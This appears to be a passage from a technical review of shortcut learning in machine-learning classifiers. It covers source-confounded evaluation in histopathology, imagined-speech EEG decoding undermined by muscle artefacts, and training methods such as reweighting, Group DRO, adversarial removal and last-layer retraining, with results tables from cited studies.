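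The method can produce uneven folds. For one property of colorectal tumours, a single fold contained over three quarters of the patients because one organisation had supplied most of the known results. Keeping each site in one fold can also hide a real biological link that occurs at only one site. The researchers didn't test whether the networks recognised compression, although earlier research had found that JPEG quality was a strong confound in TCGA.

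Later research on foundation models is consistent with this. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that Kömen and colleagues used a correction that included stain normalisation, which reduced errors but didn't eliminate them.

Not all researchers split TCGA by site. *Deep Learning-Based Inference of Mutational Signature Exposures from Histology Across Tumour Types*, published in October 2026, describes folds that separate patients, which doesn't by itself stop slides from one hospital appearing in both the training and test sets. The researchers also tested on CPTAC, a separate collection, and some of the associations from TCGA also appeared there, which is better evidence than the cross-validation alone.

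### Imagined speech in brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Some researchers hope to use it to recognise words that a person only imagines saying. Adeika and Osuagwu (2026), in *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG*, tested this on three public collections. They compared random folds within each person's data, a test on a separate session or block of trials from the same person, and a test on people absent from training:

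| Collection and task | Chance | Random folds, same person | Separate session or block, same person | New person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 competition, five phrases | 20.0% | 32.7% | 31.5% | 20.6% |
| ds003626, four words | 25.0% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| KaraOne, four words | 25.0% | 29.9% | 25.8% | 26.4% |

They also trained a decoder on each person's data and tested it on every other person in the same collection. After correction for the number of tests, decoding was not significantly above chance for any of the 482 pairs.

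A decoder might fail because it is too weak to find a signal that is present. Adeika and Osuagwu (2026) tested for this in *How large an effect would we have seen?* by weakening certain brain rhythms in the ds003626 recordings by 10%, in a pattern that depended on the word. The decoder then reached 44% on new people, so it would probably have found a real effect of that type and size.

In the competition, all 15 participants scored above their individual significance thresholds on a separate block. But accuracy rose from 26.4% with slow rhythms (8–13 Hz) to 38.2% with fast ones (62–100 Hz), where muscle activity dominates scalp recordings, so Adeika and Osuagwu don't count the result as evidence of imagined speech.

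An easier task, distinguishing imagined speech from rest, gave the opposite pattern. On KaraOne, a decoder did this with 98.0% accuracy on new people, but almost all of that accuracy came from a channel that recorded muscle activity. Deleting that channel wouldn't have removed the cue. The researchers had subtracted the average of all 68 channels from each one, a common processing step, so every other channel also contained 1/68 of the muscle signal, with its sign reversed.

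Using only the 62 scalp channels and recalculating the average from those lowered accuracy to 65.2%. Comparing periods closer together in time, to reduce the effect of slow drift, gave 61.0%. Even this result wasn't specific to imagination. The decoder labelled 61.4% of the imagination periods as imagination, but also 66.3% of the periods just before, when participants had received the prompt and were moving their mouths into position.

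### Cues that every group shares

The 98.0% result came from a strict split by participant, but it was still misleading because the muscle signal differed between rest and imagination in much the same way across participants. A grouped split can reveal a shortcut based on a cue *s* only if the cue's link to the label *y*, P(*y* | *s*, *g*), differs between groups *g*.

Suppose that all six hospitals use a portable machine for 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others. The rule "portable means pneumonia" is then right 90% of the time at every hospital, so the score stays at 90% whichever hospitals the developer holds out. Several of the cases in earlier sections, and others from the EEG collections, have this structure:

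| Cue | Groups held out | Does the split break the link? |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital's stain, where mutation rates differ between hospitals | patients | no |
| The same stain | hospitals | usually |
| PNG for every generated image, JPEG for every photograph | generators | no |
| Background noise that differs between patients and healthy speakers | speakers | no |
| Muscle activity during imagined speech | participants | no |
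| Tasks always recorded in the same order | sessions | no |

In GenImage, the format rule still classifies every image correctly when a generator is held out. The detectors described earlier did badly on many unfamiliar generators because they had learned more than the format. Each generator supplies only one label, so the test also needs photographs. If these come from the same collection as the training photographs, the developer has held out a source for only one of the two classes. In clinical speech, a split by speaker left the recording conditions linked to the diagnosis, so a classifier could classify every speaker in TORGO correctly from the gaps between words.

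The last row describes ds003626. In all 30 sessions, participants first spoke words aloud, then imagined saying them, then visualised them. A trial's position in the session therefore separated imagined from visualised trials perfectly. A decoder telling the three tasks apart in a held-out session scored 60.8% (chance is 33.3%), but the researchers can't say how much of that score came from slow changes during the session.

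Holding out prompts can fail in the same way. KaraOne contains seven short speech sounds and four words, and a decoder can tell the two kinds apart 83.7% of the time. In one test, the decoder classified prompts by whether they contained the vowel "ee", with 58.8% accuracy on prompts absent from training, where chance is 50%. All the "ee" prompts were short sounds, while most of the others were words. When Adeika and Osuagwu removed the words, accuracy fell to 51.2%.

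Developers therefore need to deal with shared cues separately from the split, as *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* does. In one of its text collections, the two classes had been processed differently, and a classifier reached an AUC of 0.996. Giving both classes the same typography and layout lowered the AUC to 0.730.

This limit also affects benchmarks designed to test models on unfamiliar sources. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many of these benchmarks don't change spurious correlations enough to lower the scores of a model that relies on them. One sign is that models that score higher on familiar sources also tend to score higher on unfamiliar ones. If the test on unfamiliar sources penalised shortcuts properly, the two scores should not have a strong positive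 correlation.

A model that relies on the link can perform worse than chance when the link reverses, as one did in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), which simulated an extreme spurious correlation.

An average over sources can hide such a reversal. If one of the six hospitals used its portable machine mainly for patients without pneumonia, the rule might be right only 10% of the time there, but the average would still be 77%. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched existing benchmarks for hidden failures of this type. They found subsets, sometimes more than half of the external test data, in which models with higher internal accuracy had lower external accuracy. Because the researchers selected the subsets for this pattern, the results show that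 failures can be hidden but not how often a new source would cause one.

### What a lower score can mean

Splitting by source changes the estimate of a model's performance, but training can still reward the model for recognizing the source. If hospital A is held out, a network can still learn that hospital B's X-rays often show pneumonia and hospital F's never do. After cross-validation, developers also often train the final model on all the data, which lets it learn the features that identify every hospital. The split can improve the model only indirectly, if the developer uses the grouped scores to choose settings or decides to collect better data.

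The estimate is also uncertain when there are few sources. Suppose a leave-one-source-out test at six hospitals, each with some pneumonia cases, gives AUCs of 0.85, 0.82, 0.80, 0.78, 0.70 and 0.61. The average is 0.76, with a 95% interval from about 0.67 to 0.85. The corresponding range for a single new hospital is about 0.51 to 1.00. More X-rays from the same six hospitals would barely narrow either range if the hospitals really differ.

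These intervals are approximate, because the six models share most of their training data. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) cites a proof that no estimator of cross-validation's variance is unbiased for every kind of data. Stratifying gives the folds similar proportions of each label, but a new hospital may have very different proportions, so stratifying can make the uncertainty look smaller than it is.

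Leinonen and colleagues compared random folds with leave-source-out splits on 103,438 ECGs from five sources, using four types of classifier. Random folds consistently overestimated performance at a new source. Leave-source-out estimates were close to right on average but varied more.

As with any external test, a lower score at a new source doesn't necessarily come from a shortcut. In that study, the average age ranged from 50 to 63 across sources. The hospital with the youngest patients also used a different labelling standard, which didn't label a normal heart rhythm separately when something else was wrong, so the researchers used a model trained on the other sources to fill in that label for abnormal recordings. Either difference could lower a classifier's score at that hospital.

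## What can training do when source and label are correlated?

Several training methods are designed to remove the advantage a network gains from recognising the source. Most need a record of each item's source or format, and all of them depend on items that break the usual pairing of source or format with label, such as photographs saved as PNGs.

### Balancing and reweighting

The simplest method gives rare combinations of label and format more weight in the training loss. An item with label *y* and format *s* gets the weight

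$$w(y,s)=\frac{P(y)\,P(s)}{P(y,s)}$$

where *P*(*y*, *s*) is the share of the collection with that combination. In the weighted data, label and format are independent. For the report's first example, in which 95% of photographs and 5% of generated images are JPEGs, the weights are:

| Group | Images | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph, JPEG | 950 | 0.53 | 500 |
| Photograph, PNG | 50 | 10 | 500 |
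| Generated, JPEG | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Generated, PNG | 950 | 0.53 | 500 |

The format rule's weighted accuracy is now only 50%. A detector that is 90% accurate on every format still scores 90%, so it beats the format rule by 40 points instead of trailing it by five.

The cost is precision, because half of the photographs' weight now rests on 50 images. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted photographs that would give an equally precise average:

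$$\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}=\frac{1{,}000^2}{950\times0.526^2+50\times10^2}\approx190$$

The 1,000 photographs therefore count as about 190. Adding JPEG photographs would barely help, since the effective number can't exceed 200 with only 50 PNGs. Adding 20 PNG photographs would raise it to about 260. A developer could instead discard images until every group has 50, but that leaves only 100 photographs.

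Reweighting balances only the property the developer recorded. Even then, it doesn't guarantee that the classifier will keep working when that property's link to the label changes, according to Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*. A classifier trained on balanced data may still use a feature that mixes the signal with the confound, and that feature's link to the label changes whenever the confound's does. A measure of fine detail, for example, might depend on both the generator and the compression. Their method therefore also requires that, in the balanced data, the confound provide no information about the label beyond what the network's internal representation already provides. For chest X-rays, they used the parts of the image outside the lungs as the confound, so they didn't need a record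 of the hospital.

### When a combination is missing

Under complete confounding, every photograph is a JPEG and every generated image is a PNG. *P*(real, PNG) and *P*(generated, JPEG) are then zero, so the weights for those two groups are undefined, and there are no images to apply them to. The two remaining groups both get a weight of 0.5, so reweighting leaves training unchanged.

When "PNG means generated" and "generator traces mean generated" give the same answer on every training image, no algorithm can determine which rule is intended without further data or an assumption. A cleverer training objective wouldn't help, because the two rules have the same average loss, the same loss in each group and the same score on any split. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) makes this point with a simple model in which reliable and spurious features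 play the same role in the training data. Training will still produce some rule, but which one depends on the network's biases, such as its tendency to learn simple cues.

If we assume that re-encoding an image never changes its label, we can train on copies of both classes saved in both formats, although traces of earlier compression may remain. It is harder to reproduce another hospital's scanner, staff and patients in software.

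Carelessly chosen source labels can also create complete confounding. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* notes that each site code in The Cancer Genome Atlas stands for one institution and one type of cancer. If a training method treated these codes as sources, each source would contain only one type of cancer, even if the institution had supplied several. In those cases, merging the institution's codes would produce a source with several types of cancer.

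### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which allows a network to do badly on a small group. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\text{loss}(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights and *n*(*g*) is the number of items in group *g*. The format rule classifies 95% of all images correctly but gets every photograph saved as a PNG wrong, so it scores poorly on this objective. The method needs a source label for every training item, but the finished classifier can process new items without one.

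Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that the objective often fails by itself. A large network can memorise its training set, which brings the loss in every group close to zero and leaves almost nothing to minimise. Reweighting has the same weakness, since multiplying a loss of zero by ten has no effect. They therefore restricted the network, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. One of their tasks was to separate landbirds from waterbirds, with the background as the confound, and another was to recognise blond hair, with gender as the confound. The accuracies on the worst group in the test data were:

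| Training settings | Birds, ordinary | Birds, Group DRO | Hair, ordinary | Hair, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The restrictions made ordinary training worse, because a network that can't fit every example loses accuracy on the smallest groups first. The improvement is also limited when a group is tiny. Only 56 training images showed waterbirds on land, and with the strong penalty, accuracy on this smallest group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group.

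### Removing information about the source

Adversarial removal adds a second classifier that tries to name the source from the network's internal representation. Training improves this classifier while changing the encoder, the part that produces the representation, to make its task harder:

$$\min_{\text{encoder, label classifier}}\ \max_{\text{source classifier}}\ L_{\text{label}}-\lambda L_{\text{source}}$$

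The two *L* terms are the classifiers' losses, and λ sets how strongly the method penalises information about the source. Developers implement this penalty with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the source classifier. The layer leaves the representation unchanged but reverses the sign of the gradient passed back to the encoder. *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025) trains a small adaptor this way to suppress hospital cues in the output of existing pathology encoders.

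The method needs a source label for every training item. It also causes errors when disease rates truly differ between sources. The earlier count for two hospitals with pneumonia rates of 34.2% and 1.2% implies that the error rates at the two must add up to at least 33 percentage points. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general bound for two sources *A* and *B*:

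$$\text{error}_A+\text{error}_B\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{\text{labels}}-d_{\text{representation}}\right)^2$$

Each *d* is a Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The bound applies when the labels differ between sources at least as much as the representations do. Removing all information about the source makes the distance between representations zero. With the two pneumonia rates, the distance between labels is about 0.40, so the errors must add up to at least 8 percentage points. This is weaker than the 33 points from direct counting, but the theorem also applies when only some of the source information is removed.

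Zhao and colleagues observed the effect on three collections of handwritten and photographed digits, in which some digits were more common in one collection than in another. Accuracy on the new collection rose during the first few rounds of adversarial training and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the original collection kept rising.

A developer can reduce this harm by removing differences between hospitals separately within each label, so that the method compares pneumonia patients only with other pneumonia patients. Another option is to reweight the data so that every hospital has the same disease rate before adversarial training starts, although the classifier's probabilities then need adjusting to each hospital's actual rate. Both approaches need patients with and without the disease from each hospital, so neither works under complete confounding.

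### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson found that a network may learn the intended signal even when its predictions rely on the shortcut. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), they trained a network on images of birds whose backgrounds always matched their type. Its worst-group accuracy on test images was 38.4%, but rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had started from weights trained on ImageNet, which probably helped it recognise birds.

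They repeated the experiment without such a start, on paired images like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit always matched the label, the networks again relied on it completely. A new classifier could still recover the harder feature from the networks' internal representations if that feature was another digit or an item of clothing, but much less well if it was a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of cases, the new classifier could recover the harder feature almost as well as a network trained without the shortcut.

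This suggests a cheap repair. The developer trains the network normally, discards its last layer, and fits a new one on a small set with equal numbers from every group. Only this set needs source labels. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Task | Ordinary training | Group DRO | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Hair colour | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| Relation between two sentences | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
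| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

Some other methods guess which training items are exceptions to the correlation, for instance by finding those an ordinary network gets wrong. But Kirichenko and colleagues note that nearly all of these methods still use source labels to choose their settings, and argue that a developer who has those labels should train on them too.

A new last layer can only reuse features the network has already learned, and its accuracy depends on how well the small set it is trained on represents the data in use. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data and found that it could improve accuracy in the worst group, but that the model remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

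### Comparisons with ordinary training

In 2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods, including Group DRO and adversarial removal, on seven datasets. Based on 45,900 trained networks, it reported that carefully tuned ordinary training was as good as the best alternatives.

This result doesn't settle whether the methods work against a known confound. In six of the seven datasets, the source changed how the images looked but probably not how they related to their labels. The benchmark therefore mainly tested whether networks could handle unfamiliar-looking images.

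Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested the methods under strong confounding. One task was to find drusen, deposits under the retina, in eye scans. To simulate noise from the recording device, they filtered out a narrow band of detail from some scans, so that the filter matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training data. The other task was to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the confound. They then tested on data without the correlation and on data where it was reversed. The AUCs were:

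| Training | Eye scans, no correlation | Eye scans, reversed | X-rays, no correlation | X-rays, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Balancing | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial removal | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Balancing and adversarial removal | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Balancing and distance correlation | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Balancing here meant repeating images from the rare groups. The last method splits the representation into one part for the diagnosis and another for the confound, and penalises the distance correlation between them, which is zero only when the two parts are independent. On the reversed X-rays it was hardly better than balancing alone. The gap was larger on the eye scans, but the balancing result varied considerably between training runs (standard deviation 0.09).

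After balancing alone, a simple classifier could still predict with 80% accuracy whether an eye scan had been filtered, using the diagnostic part of the representation. Adding the penalty reduced this accuracy to 55% (chance is 50%). A network can therefore retain a confound while relying on it much less than before.

The benefit also depended on how strong the correlation was. On the eye scans, clear gains appeared only when at least about 90% of the images followed the pattern. At 98%, the best methods gained 40 to 50 points on the reversed test, but adversarial removal no longer matched them. The experiment covered one known confound at a time, and Müller and Berens warn that a network may switch to another shortcut once training removes the first.

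Real differences between medical centres are harder to correct. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) trained tissue classifiers on slides from two centres and varied how strongly centre and diagnosis were correlated. They measured the correlation with Cramér's *V*, which is 0 when the two are unrelated, 1 when they are completely confounded, and 0.9 in the JPEG example. The test slides always had a *V* of 0. Accuracy fell as the correlation in training increased, and the drop was large for most combinations of encoder and dataset.

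Each classifier's score was roughly its average balanced accuracy across the five levels of correlation. With one way of combining a slide's patches, the average score over four datasets ranged from 67.3% for the encoder KAIKO to 85.0% for CONCH. ComBat, the harmonisation method described earlier, lowered the score in 34 of 48 comparisons, and the average change over all 48 was a drop of 0.63 points. It helped in 9 of 12 comparisons on the Camelyon16 slides but in only 1 of 12 on breast cancers from The Cancer Genome Atlas. The highest level of correlation may partly explain the poor result, because ComBat can't separate the effect of the centre from that of the diagnosis there.

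### Collecting the missing combinations

The most reliable fix is to record every class on every device. One dataset in *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts between real data sources, contains images of cells given 1,139 genetic treatments, photographed in separate laboratory batches. Each of the 33 training batches contains one sample of every treatment, so recognising the batch doesn't help a network identify the treatment. A hospital study could come close to this by assigning patients to machines at random, whatever their suspected diagnosis.

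When the equipment is the main concern, researchers can record the same subject on several devices. *SCORPION* (2025) provides tissue patches, each captured on five scanners, so any change in a model's answer for the same patch must come from the scanning. Such a test can reveal problems that the AUC doesn't show. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* cites a study of identical slides in which the AUC stayed largely stable between scanners but the predicted probabilities shifted, which could move a patient across a treatment threshold.

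Matched recordings can also serve as training data. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, added a loss that pulls together a model's representations of the same tissue from different scanners, and report that this reduced scanner bias. The fine-tuning study, whose gains in robustness appear in the medical section, applies the idea to stains as well as scanners. In its training task, which needs no diagnoses, the encoder receives a patch recorded with one combination of stain and scanner and must pick out the same piece of tissue from 900 patches recorded with another. All 900 share one stain and scanner, so the encoder can't find the match by recognising either.

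Training excluded two scanners and three stains. When tested on these, the encoders found the matching patch among 256 candidates 99.1 to 99.7% of the time across scanners and 88.3 to 93.1% across stains. The tissue was the same as in training, so this tests generalization to new scanners and stains rather than to new patients. Classification accuracy on the robustness benchmark barely changed, but the predicted probabilities became less reliable for several encoders.

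When the correlated source is a codec, software can create the missing combination, such as real speech that has been through the codec. Neural audio codecs compress speech with a neural network, and some speech generators use the same codecs. Earlier detectors were trained on codec-compressed recordings as stand-ins for fakes, so they could mistake legitimately compressed speech for a fake. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) instead passes both real and fake speech through the codecs, keeps the original labels, and trains the detector to represent each recording and its compressed copy similarly.

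Even a small crossed sample, containing every combination of label and source, is useful for testing. Suppose a developer has 1,000 JPEG photographs and 1,000 PNG fakes, and collects 100 PNG photographs and 100 JPEG fakes. A classifier that had learned only the file format would get all 200 new images wrong, while a detector that is right 90% of the time would get about 180 right. Twenty images would be enough to distinguish the two. Measuring partial reliance on format takes more images, because an accuracy of 80% on 100 images has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

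Training on all 100 PNG photographs, with weights, would give the photographs an effective sample size of about 360 but leave no PNG photographs for testing. Training on 50 of them would give an effective sample size of 190, as in the first example, and leave the other 50 for testing. Alternatively, the developer could fit a new last layer on 50 images from each of the four groups.

The new sample can introduce its own confound. If all the PNG photographs come from one camera, a network may learn to treat that camera's images as exceptions to the format rule and keep using the rule on other images. The developer should therefore use several cameras and include some new JPEG photographs and PNG fakes collected in the same way.
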